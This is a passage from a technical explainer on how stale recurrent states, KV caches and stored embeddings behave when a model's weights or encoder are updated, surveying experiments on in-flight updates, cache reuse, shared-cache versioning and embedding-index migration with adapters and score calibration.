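Later experiments often found that refreshing old states made little difference. In *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent agents that use each batch of experience for at most 32 updates and then discard it. Recomputing the saved states every other pass through the data improved performance slightly, but not enough to justify running the network over the whole batch again. They also recomputed their estimates of how good each action had been, so the small gain may not have come from the fresher states. They suggest that staleness may matter more for agents that keep old experience for longer.

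*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that keep old experience. Refreshing each replayed state by adjusting it to reduce the training error made little difference compared with leaving it stale.

Clark and colleagues avoided saving recurrent states by storing the recurrent network's inputs instead. A frozen image classifier encodes each frame once as 512 numbers, which the agent stores. During training, the recurrent network reads the last 160 of these encodings and computes its state with the current weights. A second, trainable encoder processes only the latest observation. With its original settings, R2D2 encodes 15,360 observations per training batch, a third of them only for burn-in. Clark and colleagues' agent encodes 512, although its batches also train far fewer Q-values. It scored 22.9% higher on five Atari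 games than an ordinary recurrent version of the same agent and took 84% less time. The ordinary version could look back only 20 steps, because training it on a longer history would have taken too long.

The researchers then replaced the frozen classifier with the agent's own encoder, which kept changing after producing the stored encodings. In their setup, an encoding could stay in memory for about 16,000 training steps. Performance was only slightly worse than with the frozen classifier. Using a slowly changing average of the encoder should have made the encodings less stale, but it hurt performance, so staleness was probably not the main limit. The trainable encoder for the latest observation may also have made the agent less dependent on its stored history. Adding stored states or another 80 steps of burn-in made little difference, perhaps because 160 steps of context already gave the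 recurrent state time to recover.

#### World models that refresh their states

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, so that an agent can practise in imagined situations. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses versions of Dreamer, a family of agents that train their world model on replayed experience. The model combines a recurrent state with a second, partly random state. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Dreamer infers the second state from the recurrent state and the recorded observation, so the current weights recompute it during training.

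A replayed stretch still needs a recurrent state to start from. Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 agent (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025) saves its states while it acts and starts replayed stretches from them. Training computes new states for each stretch anyway, and these overwrite the old ones. This avoids the extra pass that Pleines and colleagues found too computationally demanding, but a stretch that training has not used for a long time keeps its old states.

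#### A case where small differences matter

Stale states can do much more damage when training inserts them throughout a network. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning for language models, which usually uses a fast program, the sampler, to write the answers and a slower one, the trainer, to compute the gradients. The two programs' hidden states differ even for the same text, for example because the sampler stores its weights less precisely. The researchers recorded the sampler's hidden states and inserted them into the trainer's computation because users will later receive answers from a model that runs like the sampler.

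At each layer, the trainer replaces its hidden state h_trainer with

h_trainer + sg(h_sampler − h_trainer),

where sg tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The sum equals the sampler's hidden state, but the gradient still flows through the trainer's weights.

This worked well when the two programs differed by a fixed amount. In another test, the sampler wrote 64 batches at once and the trainer then made 64 updates, so the last batch came from weights 63 updates old. Replaying the hidden states now failed on both a number puzzle and school maths. Training succeeded on both only when the researchers reduced the influence of tokens whose recorded and recomputed states disagreed. Each token received the weight

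w = max(0, 1 − d/τ),

where d is one minus the cosine similarity at the layer with the worst match. For the number puzzle, the threshold τ was 0.0001, so the trainer ignored a token completely once the similarity at any layer fell to 0.9999. For school maths, the limit was 0.999.

These limits are far stricter than the 0.98 that was acceptable for the robot embeddings, but they do not show that a language model tolerates only slight drift. Reducing the influence of many tokens also slows training, which keeps the trainer closer to the sampler. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the improvement. The robot system also stored vectors from a single encoder, while their method replaced the hidden states at every layer.

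### Choosing what to save

Raw inputs are the safest thing to save because no weight update can make an image or a sentence stale, but training on them takes the most computation. Raw text takes up much less space than hidden states. In one experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues, a batch of 256 answers, each up to 8,192 tokens long, could produce 370 gibibytes of hidden states, while the tokens would fit into about eight megabytes at four bytes each.

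Freezing the early layers suits small devices and robots with a good pretrained encoder. The stored activations stay valid as long as the normalisation statistics are also frozen, but the agent can then learn only in the layers above. On CORe50, moving the replay layer from conv5_4 to pool6 lowered accuracy by more than 12 points, about three times as much as the ageing of stored activations did.

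Refreshing saved states lets the whole network keep learning. It requires the raw inputs, so it saves no storage, and it's worth the computation mainly when training produces the new states anyway, as in DreamerV3. Another option is to keep the network's new states close to the saved ones. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes a method for language models that splits each stored hidden state into many separate features and penalises later training for moving a feature too far from its stored value. Features that normally vary a lot can move further. This limits the drift that makes saved states outdated, but a strict limit could make new tasks harder to learn, as Si and Qin's drift penalty did for image classifiers.

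Accepting some error is reasonable if the agent replaces its memory quickly or combines old states with fresh observations. Clark and colleagues' results support this for Atari games, but the failed language-model runs show that even 63 updates can be too many for some kinds of training. All of these options except saving raw inputs also require the developers to keep the same model design.

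## What happens when the weights change while an agent is working?

Some systems change a language model's weights while it is generating an answer. In such an in-flight update, the program running the model pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues from the next token. It often keeps the KV cache, so the updated model attends to keys and values computed with older weights.

Developers introduced in-flight updates to speed up reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers at once, and the longest can take up to five times as long as the shortest, according to *Magistral* (2025), a report on the AI company Mistral's first reasoning models. If the trainer waits for the longest answer before each update, many processors sit idle.

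### One task under three versions

Suppose a coding agent has to find out why a program charges some customers twice.

1. Version 1 reads the instructions and part of the program. The cache now holds keys and values for 30,000 tokens, all computed by version 1.
2. Version 2 arrives, runs some tests and reads the results, which adds 20,000 tokens. It attends to version 1's entries while it computes its own, so its entries also depend partly on the older weights.
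3. Version 3 arrives and needs the name of a file that the instructions told the agent not to edit. It computes a query and compares it with the keys from version 1. If the update has shifted the latent space, the query may match a different file name better, or version 3 may misread the value it finds.

The instructions still exist as text, so the operator can rebuild the cache by running all 50,000 tokens through version 3. This removes every stale key and value, but the text still contains the decisions that versions 1 and 2 made.

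### Evidence from training that the harm is small

In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a stale cache changes a model's behaviour. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion weights on mathematics and saved the weights after every training step. As the model then wrote sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, they switched it to the next saved version about every 64 tokens, up to a lag of 32 updates. They compared the resulting probabilities with those of the latest version.

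Keeping the old cache gave only slightly higher divergence than recomputing it at every switch. Sequences written entirely by the oldest version diverged more, and the gap grew with the number of updates. This held at three stages of training. In a full training run on 128 processors, the system reached the same reward about twice as fast as the researchers estimated conventional training would. It also learned about as much from each example as conventional training with a moderate lag.

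Mistral's system sends new weights to its processors in less than five seconds and does not refresh the cache. The *Magistral* report suggests that this may work because the training loss already corrects for answers from older versions of the model. Such corrections typically weight each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was written. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, the token counts 0.8 times as much. This protects training, but a user of a live agent would still receive the token.

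*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, says that in-flight updates with the old cache made training up to four times faster without hurting accuracy. In a two-hour benchmark, these updates raised the speed from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second. Without them, every processor had to finish its answers, discard its cache and then update, so most of the gain may come from not waiting. The benchmark measured only speed, and it does not show how much time recomputing the cache would have taken. The evidence on accuracy includes a complete training run that the team repeated with its newer system. The repeat took six days instead of 15 and gave similar results, but the team had also changed other parts of the system.

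Other teams keep the cache but limit how old an answer can get. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards answers more than one training step old, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes one that discards answers written by too many versions of the model. But the operator of a live agent can't simply discard a user's half-finished task.

### Why one team rebuilds the cache

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, chose differently for an agent that repairs software. Each attempt can last 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, so it often spans several updates. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, combines attention layers with recurrent layers.

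Unlike the KV cache, a recurrent layer's state has no separate entry for each token, so a program cannot pick out the stale part and replace it. The layer shrinks the state slightly and adds to it at every step, so the influence of the old weights fades as the agent continues. Computing the exact state under the new weights requires rerunning the whole history, as with R2D2's recurrent states.

The researchers took 96 recorded attempts and cut each one at about 32,000 tokens. They gave the model caches from weights ten updates older and measured its predictions for the next 512 tokens that the agent had written. They then computed the KL divergence from its predictions with a fresh cache:

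| Stale part | Average KL per token |
|---|---|
| Attention keys and values | 0.00038 |
| Recurrent layers' state | 0.00035 |
| Both | 0.00072 |

With both parts stale, the divergence was 5.7 times as large as from rounding differences alone, which the researchers measured by processing the same text in two pieces instead of one. This is still small, equivalent to a shift from 50% to about 52% in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Because it is an average, the shifts could be much larger at a few important tokens, such as the name of a file to delete.

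Liu and colleagues now discard all cached state after every update and recompute it. Their test measured predictions rather than whether the agent finished its tasks. The agent's success rate on its training tasks rose from around 80% to 93% when they fixed the system, but they also changed the numerical precision and the scheduling, so the rise does not show what recomputing the cache contributed.

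The number of updates cannot explain why the two teams chose differently, because Piché and colleagues tested a lag of 32 updates and Liu and colleagues tested only ten. The recurrent layers explain at most part of the difference, because the stale attention cache alone caused about three times as much divergence as rounding did. Length may also explain some of it, since the agent's history was about 16 times as long as the sequences in *PipelineRL*. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the two systems. The teams may also have tolerated different amounts of error, since both found that stale caches increased divergence.

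### Larger updates and exact details

A public release can change a model much more than a few training steps do. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave four newly released models the caches of predecessors with the same architecture and size. The models had to find a value in a list of records, and the table shows the results for lists of about 32,000 tokens.

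| Update | Accuracy with new cache | Accuracy with old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The last column gives the share of the new model's correct answers with its own cache that became wrong with the old one. An increase in overall accuracy can hide such losses. With the old cache, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 lost 13 of its 49 correct answers but corrected 24 wrong ones. Its predecessor was better at this task, and the old cache carried over some of that advantage.

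For the same DeepSeek update, the effect of keeping the old cache depended on the task. Tao and colleagues measured the difference between predictions with the old and new caches on a scale from 0 to 100. In the list task, the difference rose from 2.9 with 512 tokens to 30.6 with 32,000. When the model continued ordinary documents, the difference stayed between 3.0 and 3.6 at every length. Nearby words and grammar help a model continue a document, but it can only get an arbitrary value in a list from the cache. An agent that needs an exact file name or customer number from much earlier in its task may therefore be affected more than an agent writing ordinary prose.

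The old cache also changed answers to questions about real text. Tao and colleagues asked where a man's father had died. With its own cache, the DeepSeek model answered Washington, D.C., but with the old cache it answered St. Louis, which the text linked to the son. Scores fell by three and seven points on two sets of questions that required combining several facts, and hardly changed on two others.

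#### When an old cache cancels an update

A cache also contains the older model's interpretation of its instructions. Tao and colleagues showed this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a version that had not been trained to follow instructions. On its own, it usually repeated the question instead of answering, and scored 0% on the list task. With a cache from the trained version, it scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens.

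An old cache can also lower a newer model's score. In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) updated a LoRA adapter on a model with seven billion weights 32 times. In a controlled test, the updates raised the model's score from 53.8% to 58.8% with a recomputed cache, but only to 54.8% with the cache from before the updates. In a test with larger updates and questions about Wikipedia text, the divergence was below 0.007 after four updates but reached 3.75 after 32. Training raised the model's score from 7.1 to 16.4, but with the old cache it fell back to 7.0.

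An update meant to correct a fault may therefore not fully correct it in sessions that are already open. A test that runs each task entirely on the new version would not reveal this.

### Old caches can reach new models by accident

An operator may intend to recompute every cache and still load an old one. Large services often keep cached keys and values in a store that many machines share, so that one machine can reuse another's work on the same text. During a gradual release, some machines run the old weights and others run the new ones. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined three programs that connect machines to such stores. All three labelled cached items by their text and some details of the model, but not by the version of its weights.

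The researchers started a machine with new weights while the store still held state from the old version. The machine loaded this stale state for all 100 requests without an error message, and its accuracy was 0.73. When they added the model version to the label on the stored state, the machine recomputed the state and its accuracy reached 0.92. This was a hard case because they had trained the two versions to give opposite answers about whether a review was positive. In another test, an instruction-tuned model read its base model's cache for 18 of 20 prompts, and its accuracy stayed at 0.94.

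Adding the version to the label prevents the mix-up, and any delay it added was too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs. It takes more storage because the store keeps separate copies for each version. An agent that learns on a user's device needs a similar safeguard. *LOCAL* (2026), which describes such agents, notes that adapter updates make cached state invalid. The device must also install each update all at once, so that no answer comes from a half-updated model.

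### Pause, continue or finish on the old version

An operator with an open session can pause to recompute the cache, continue with the stale one, or let the old version finish the task. The time each choice takes depends on the hardware and the length of the session. The following estimate assumes that

- loading the new weights takes one second,
- the model reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 50,
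- the session already contains 60,000 tokens, and
- the agent has another 20,000 tokens to write.

| Choice | Pause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the cache | 1 + 60,000/10,000 = 7 seconds | The new version works with fresh state |
| Keep the stale cache | 1 second | The new version may misread earlier details |
| Finish on the old version | None | The old version stays in use for at least 20,000/50 = 400 seconds |

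The loading time is realistic for a fast system. *When Shards Fly* (2026) reports pauses that work out to about one second per update, down from about seven, for a model with 30 billion weights on 16 processors. The reading and writing speeds are round numbers for illustration. If the operator interrupts 20 such sessions on the same processor, recomputing all their caches takes 20 × 6 = 120 seconds, so the last user waits about two minutes.

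A training system may face this pause after every step, thousands of times in a run, which is a strong reason to keep using stale caches. If a product has a new release every five hours, a seven-second pause per release takes up only 0.04% of a single session's time, so the argument for using stale caches is much weaker.

Letting a session finish on the old version avoids stale state, and the agent behaves as it did when that version was tested before release. The operator needs enough memory for both sets of weights until the last old session ends. This approach is a poor choice if the update fixes a serious fault, because a session that lasts for days could keep the faulty version running that long. If the new model has a different architecture, it usually can't read the old cache, so the operator has to recompute the cache or wait for the session to end.

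Some systems recompute only part of the state, or delay the recomputation. In the training system that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, the model finishes its current turn with the old cache, then recomputes the full context before the next turn. An agent that is already waiting for a test to run or a web page to load could recompute during the wait, which would hide some of the delay. Cao and colleagues recompute only the layers where they expect the stale state to do the most harm. Over 32 updates, they recomputed an average of 5.4% of the layers, which removed 92% of the divergence. A request took 2.30 seconds, compared with 4.16 seconds with full recomputation. In a separate test, however, meeting their standard required recomputing every affected layer in 17 of 72 cases.

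An operator with enough memory could also prepare the new cache in the background, much as Guu and colleagues rebuilt their index during training. In the example, the old version would write another 300 tokens during the six seconds of recomputation. The new version could read those tokens in 0.03 seconds and then take over. This assumes that running both versions at once slows neither down.

### Live products and robots

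Most of this evidence comes from training systems, and the rest from benchmarks and test servers. None of it covers users' open sessions in a live product or a robot that receives an update during a task. A bad answer in training is one example among thousands, but a deployed agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone notices the error.

How often the problem can arise depends on how long the tasks take. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 per second, so every release arrives while the model is working on some of them. Code suggestions are short, so the old version could finish those in progress with almost no delay to the release. Composer, the company's coding agent, works on longer tasks and can receive several updates a day.

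Cursor's training works best on data from the current model, which gives it another reason to keep each Composer task on one version. Even with such data, the learning signal is noisy and requires large batches. A task that switches to a new version partway through produces data from both versions. If the new version read a cache computed by the old one, some of its actions would come from a mix of new weights and old state that neither version would produce alone.

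A robot may not be able to pause safely whenever an update is ready. If it sends ten movement commands per second, it misses 70 of them during a seven-second pause, which could be dangerous while it is lifting a pan of hot water. Its developers could delay the update until its arms are empty and at rest.

A robot that watches continuously has no natural end of session, and recomputing its running state requires the original video. At one frame per second, it records 28,800 frames in eight hours. If it has kept only a small selection of them, it cannot rebuild the same state with the new weights. It could instead run its latest frames through the new weights, as burn-in does for a recurrent agent, and look up earlier events in its stored records.

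## Can stored embeddings be carried over to a new encoder?

After an encoder update, a search may compare a new query with old keys from a different latent space. Developers can repair the mismatch in four ways:

| Route | What developers change | Original inputs they need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-embed everything | Every stored vector | All of them | A pass of the new encoder over every item, and a new index |
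| Train a compatible encoder | The new encoder's training | None | A less accurate new encoder |
| Map new queries into the old space | Every query | A sample, or a working copy of the old encoder | Searches still depend on the old vectors |
| Map old vectors into the new space | Every stored vector | A sample, or a working copy of the old encoder | A cheap pass over the vectors, which cannot restore missing details |

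### Re-embedding everything

Re-embedding gives every item the vector it would have had if the new encoder had been there from the start. The usual procedure keeps the old index in service until the new one is ready:

1. The developers run every stored picture or text through the new encoder.
2. They build a second index from the new vectors while the old encoder and index continue to answer searches.
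3. They test the new index, then switch searches to the new encoder and the new index together.
4. They delete the old index.

Until the last step, the system has to store both indexes and write every new memory to both. Building the second index is a separate job from computing the vectors. Many large indexes link each vector to some of its neighbours so that a search can follow the links instead of checking every item, but a new encoder changes which items are close together. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a method that, once the new vectors have been computed, keeps old links whose relative length has changed little and searches for replacements only for the others.

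Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that embedding a million items takes half an hour to an hour on one A100 graphics processor and a billion items take three to six weeks. The same paper also gives an estimate of about 100 processor-hours for a million items, so these figures are rough. A single agent's memory is usually much smaller. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, re-embedded the memories of simulated agents for about $0.013 each, and performance recovered in all 96 cases.

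For one agent, missing inputs are therefore a bigger obstacle than computation. If the household robot saved an embedding of each picture but deleted the pictures to protect the residents' privacy, the new encoder has nothing to process. If the robot kept captions, the developers can embed those, but they can't recover anything the captions left out.

### Training the new encoder to stay compatible

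Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, introduced backward-compatible training for face search. During training, an encoder feeds a classifier, a final layer that decides which person a vector belongs to. Developers normally discard this layer afterwards. Shen and colleagues kept the old encoder's classifier, froze it and used it to train the new encoder:

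L = L_new + λ · L_influence

L_new is the new encoder's ordinary classification error with its own new classifier. L_influence is the frozen old classifier's error on the new encoder's vectors, and λ sets its weight. L_influence is small only if the new vectors for a person lie in the region the old classifier assigns to that person, which is also where the person's old vectors lie.

The researchers measured how often a search identified the right person at a fixed rate of false alarms. The old encoder scored 59.3% with its own stored vectors. With those same vectors, an independently trained new encoder scored 0%, while compatible encoders scored 67.2% to 70.7%. Re-embedding everything with the independent encoder raised its score to 76.9%. An encoder trained with a simpler penalty, on the distance between each picture's old and new vectors, scored only 0.5%. The researchers suspect that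 this penalty restricted the new encoder too tightly.

Compatibility can also last through several updates. The researchers trained a third encoder to be compatible with the second, without using the first. It still identified 36.1% of people when its vectors were compared with those stored by the first encoder, which had identified 22.6%. However, the method failed when the new encoder's training loss or output layer differed too much from the old one's. One new encoder, whose output layer replaced negative numbers with zero, reached only 17.7%.

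A compatible encoder is also less accurate than an unrestricted one. Even after re-embedding, Shen and colleagues' compatible encoders identified about 74% of people, compared with 76.9% for the independent encoder. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, found a larger loss when they updated an encoder trained on 500 kinds of image to one trained on 1,000. Compatible training lowered the new encoder's accuracy from 68.1% to 62.4%. When the compatible encoder was used with the old vectors, its accuracy was 46.9%, barely above the old encoder's 46.5%. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) also concludes that such methods make an encoder worse at telling items apart. Developers who use another company's encoder usually can't use compatible training, because they don't control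 how the encoder is trained.

### Mapping new queries into the old space

An embedding adapter works with any two trained encoders. Developers fit it on a sample of items embedded with both. To run a search, the program embeds the question with the new encoder, uses the adapter to convert the result into the old encoder's vector space, and looks it up in the unchanged old index.

The simplest adapter is a rotation. Let the columns of the matrix A be the old vectors of the sampled items, and the columns of B their new vectors in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises

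‖A − RB‖²_F, subject to RᵀR = I.

The first expression adds up the squared distances between the old vectors and the converted new ones. The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles among the new vectors unchanged. To solve the problem, a program computes the singular value decomposition of ABᵀ, which factors it as UΣVᵀ. U and V are themselves rotations or reflections, and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best map is

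R = UVᵀ.

This follows from expanding the sum of squares into ‖A‖²_F + ‖B‖²_F − 2·tr(RBAᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, and tr(RBAᵀ) equals tr(UᵀRVΣ). The matrix UᵀRV is a rotation or reflection, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when UᵀRV = I, which gives R = UVᵀ.

#### Turning the queries back by 50°

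In the rotation example, the old encoder placed the glasses at 0° and the cat at 60°, and the new one turns everything by 50°. The developers can fit an adapter from these two items:

1. The old vectors are (1, 0) and (0.50, 0.87). The new ones are (0.64, 0.77) and (−0.34, 0.94).
2. ABᵀ has the rows (0.47, 1.24) and (−0.30, 0.81).
3. Its decomposition gives an R with the rows (0.64, 0.77) and (−0.77, 0.64), which turns every vector back by 50°.
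4. The new encoder places the question about the glasses at (0.64, 0.77). The adapter converts this to (0.64 × 0.64 + 0.77 × 0.77, −0.77 × 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.77) = (1, 0).
5. The question now has a cosine of 1 with the glasses and 0.5 with the cat, so the program returns the right memory.

One item would not have been enough to determine the map, because a reflection would have fitted it equally well. If the two encoders produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, developers can use the rectangular version of the map in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026). It preserves all angles if the new vectors have fewer dimensions than the old ones. If they have more, part of each new vector cannot be represented in the old space.

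Real encoders rarely differ by an exact rotation. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rotation still works if the dot products between items are similar in both encoders. After the best rotation, the average squared distance between matching vectors is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of entries in a vector and δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two encoders' dot products. For vectors of length one with 768 entries and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.39, so the average cosine is at least about 0.80. That could be too low for an index full of similar kitchen scenes, although real encoders may align better than this worst case.

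#### How well adapters work

Vejendla compared three kinds of adapter on collections of a million items, fitting each on 20,000 pairs. The first is the rotation, and the second is a low-rank affine map, which multiplies the vector by two thin matrices and adds a constant vector. The third is a small neural network that adds a correction to the vector. The table shows each adapter's top-ten recall as a share of the recall achieved by full re-embedding.

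| Encoder change | No adapter | Rotation | Low-rank map | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to MPNet, three text collections | 59–72% | 95–97% | 97–98% | 98–99% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, images | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| GloVe to MPNet, text | 21.3% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% |

The adapters added less than 10 microseconds to each query and took about a minute or less to fit. The paper's main result, that adapters recover 95–99% of the recall of full re-embedding, comes from the first two rows, where the encoder changes seem to have been mild. Even without an adapter, the new queries in those rows achieved at least 59% of full recall, while the independently trained face encoders of Shen and colleagues achieved nothing. GloVe is a much older method that assigns a fixed vector to each word, and even the best adapter from GloVe to MPNet lost more than a quarter of the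 recall.

In one of the text collections, the remaining misses often involved items on the border between two topics, or names that were rare in the adapter's training data. A robot's only record of a pair of reading glasses could be such a rare item. A single adapter also struggles when different kinds of items have moved in different ways. In an artificial test of this problem, one adapter recovered 85% of full recall, and two specialised adapters recovered 94%.

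#### Comparing an adapter with the old encoder

An adapter can recover 95% of the new encoder's recall and still give worse results than keeping the old encoder. If the old encoder finds 90% of the right items and the new one finds 93%, the adapter finds 0.95 × 93%, or about 88%.

*When the Bill Falls* tests five kinds of adapter on 15 pairs of encoders. In an update from MiniLM to bge-base, full re-embedding raised recall from 83% to 88%, so an adapter had to reach 94.7% of the new recall to match the old encoder. A rotation reached 47%, and the best adapter reached 64%. Adapters beat the old encoder in only one of the 15 pairs, an update between two sizes of the same Qwen3 embedding model, where the best adapter gained less than half a percentage point.

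These results look much worse than Vejendla's partly because the studies measured different things. *When the Bill Falls* counts how many of the documents people judged relevant appear in the results. Vejendla counted an item as correct if the new encoder placed it among the query's nearest neighbours, and did not compare the adapters with the old encoder searching its own index. The two studies also used different encoder pairs and collections. Maystre and colleagues report that a stronger query encoder can greatly improve searches of old document vectors once a rotation aligns its vectors with them, so the outcome may depend on the encoder pair. Developers can check how well an adapter works for their pair by testing it against the old encoder on their own data.

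An adapter is still useful if the old encoder is no longer available or other programs depend on the old vectors. At LinkedIn, many prediction models use embeddings of members and jobs, and retraining them all for a new version can take months. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen et al., 2025) describes a linear map that converts each new embedding into an approximation of the previous version. In tests on live traffic, the converted embeddings caused no loss in performance. The older models could keep running, but they did not benefit from the improved embeddings.

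### What no map can restore

A rotation repaired the earlier example because the old encoder had given the glasses and the cat different vectors. Suppose instead that the old encoder gave reading glasses and sunglasses the same vector, and the new one places them 30° apart. Any map h from the old space to the new one receives the same input for both, so it must give the same output. Mapping the queries back to the old space does not help either, because every query has the same cosine with both memories there.

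Ramanujan and colleagues illustrate this with an encoder trained to tell red objects from blue ones. It needs to record only colour, so its vectors may contain nothing about shape. In that case, if a later encoder also distinguishes shapes, no map from the old vectors to the new ones can recover which blue objects were circles and which were squares.

Their method maps old vectors into the new space. The developers train a small network h to minimise

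‖h(f_old(x), s(x)) − f_new(x)‖²

over items x that they have run through both encoders. Here s(x) is side-information, a second vector that the system saves with every item in case a future encoder needs details that the old one ignores. It comes from a separate encoder trained without labels. When the update arrives, the developers pass every stored vector through h once and build a new index. They do not need the original pictures of the stored items, and the network is much cheaper to run than an image encoder.

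In the update from 500 to 1,000 kinds of image, accuracy was 46.5% with the old encoder and 68.1% after full re-embedding. Mapping the old vectors gave 61.8% without side-information and 65.0% with it. The large gain without side-information suggests the old vectors contained useful details that ordinary searches in the old space had missed.

Errors build up if developers map the same vectors repeatedly. In a sequence of three encoders, mapping the first encoder's vectors to the third in two steps gave 57.4% accuracy with side-information, while mapping them directly gave 59.9%. Without side-information, the results were 44.9% and 53.9%. Keeping the original vectors after an update is therefore worthwhile, although it takes more storage. Side-information helps only if the system saved it before the update, when nobody knew which details the next encoder would need.

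### Searching a half-migrated memory

Re-embedding a large store takes time, so an operator may want to use the new vectors as they arrive. Goyal and Ray tested what happens when old and new vectors share one index. They wrote 48 artificial agent histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that no model could already know them, and split the histories into short passages. Two language models answered the questions using the eight highest-scoring passages from a search. The encoder was updated from bge-large version 1.0 to version 1.5, both of which produce vectors with 1,024 entries.

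| Index | Correct answers | Needed passages found |
|---|---|---|
| All old vectors | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 52.1% |
| All new vectors | 54.5% | 60.0% |

The mixed index gained 5.0 points over the old one, less than half of the 11.9 points gained by full re-embedding, and the system raised no error. A developer who compared accuracy only before and after the update would see an improvement and might not notice that half the vectors were still old. Those old vectors make some of the shortfall unavoidable. The mixed index scored about one point below the 48.5% average of the two complete indexes, so mixing itself may account for only that one point. But the two encoders are versions of the same model, and mixing vectors from less closely related encoders could reduce accuracy much more. Goyal and Ray advise building the new index separately and switching when it is complete,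 or keeping the two sets of vectors apart if the change must be gradual.

#### Why the scores are not comparable

If the old and new vectors are kept apart, the system has to search each set with a matching query vector and then merge the two lists of results. Ranking the merged list by cosine similarity can be unreliable, because a score of 0.6 may be an excellent match for one encoder and a poor one for the other.

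Byun, Chang and Moon (2026), in *PoTAS*, studied this in searches between pictures and captions. In one test, each caption had a single matching picture, and the update replaced the image-and-text encoder CLIP with a much larger model. For every caption, the top re-embedded picture scored higher than any picture with an old vector, so the merged list always started with a re-embedded picture. If a tenth of the pictures had new vectors, the right picture could come first for only about a tenth of the captions. On average across four encoder updates, accuracy dropped sharply when migration began and stayed below the old encoder's until at least 70% of the items had new vectors.

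Earlier experiments with merged lists gave much better results. Byun and colleagues attribute this to the similar encoders used and to the fact that each query had 49 to 99 right answers, spread over both parts of the collection. When they repeated the tests but moved all the right answers for a query together, accuracy dropped in those tests too. An agent looking for the one record of where the glasses are is closer to this harder case.

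Their remedy converts each new score S into a·S + b before merging, with

a = σ_old/σ_new and b = μ_old − a·μ_new.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the highest scores in each part, because only high scores can reach the top of the merged list. Suppose the top scores average 0.30 in the old part, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.60 in the new part, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then a = 0.5 and b = 0, so a new score of 0.66 becomes 0.33. It now ranks below an old score of 0.34.

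A larger part also tends to have higher top scores because it contains more items. The method therefore samples scores from each part in proportion to its size. When a tenth of the items have new vectors, it takes two top scores from the new part and 18 from the old. The full method also adjusts b for each query.

Averaged over the whole migration, plain merging ranked a correct item first for 58% of queries. The conversion raised this to 68.5%, and further training the adapters on their most misleading matches raised it to 72%. On average, the combined method beat the old encoder from the start of the migration. The researchers tested only search, not whether agents completed more tasks.

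### Spreading the work over time

Another way to migrate gradually is to re-embed items when searches first need them. The old encoder and index pick, say, 50 candidates for each question. The new encoder embeds any candidates that do not have new vectors yet, ranks all 50 and saves the new vectors. The ranking uses only vectors from the new encoder, so the scores are comparable. The system still needs the original inputs and both encoders.

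*When the Bill Falls* reports that, in the update from MiniLM to bge-base, this method came within 0.23 percentage points of the new encoder's recall after re-embedding 26% of a million passages. Embedding 50 passages during a search took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

The share of the store that the method has to re-embed can be estimated in advance. If each search picks K candidates from N items, the expected share after m searches is at most

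1 − (1 − K/N)^m.

For 50 candidates per search, a million passages and 6,980 searches, the limit is 29.5%. The measured share was about 25% to 27%, because some passages were candidates in several searches.

The researchers conclude that reusing an old index only postpones re-embedding. An adapter or a list of candidates lets the operator use the new encoder earlier, but every item in the old index needs a new vector before the operator can delete that index. Vejendla agrees that an adapter only postpones the work. This conclusion holds only if the operator wants to retire the old index. An operator could instead leave rarely used memories in the old space indefinitely, but would then have to keep the old index and a way to search it.

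Deferring re-embedding saves little in a small memory. If a household robot has 5,000 memories and considers 50 for each question, 100 questions could require new vectors for up to 63% of them. If the robot still has its pictures and captions, re-embedding everything before the switch is simpler and avoids a period with two latent spaces.

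## Does keeping memory as text avoid these failures?

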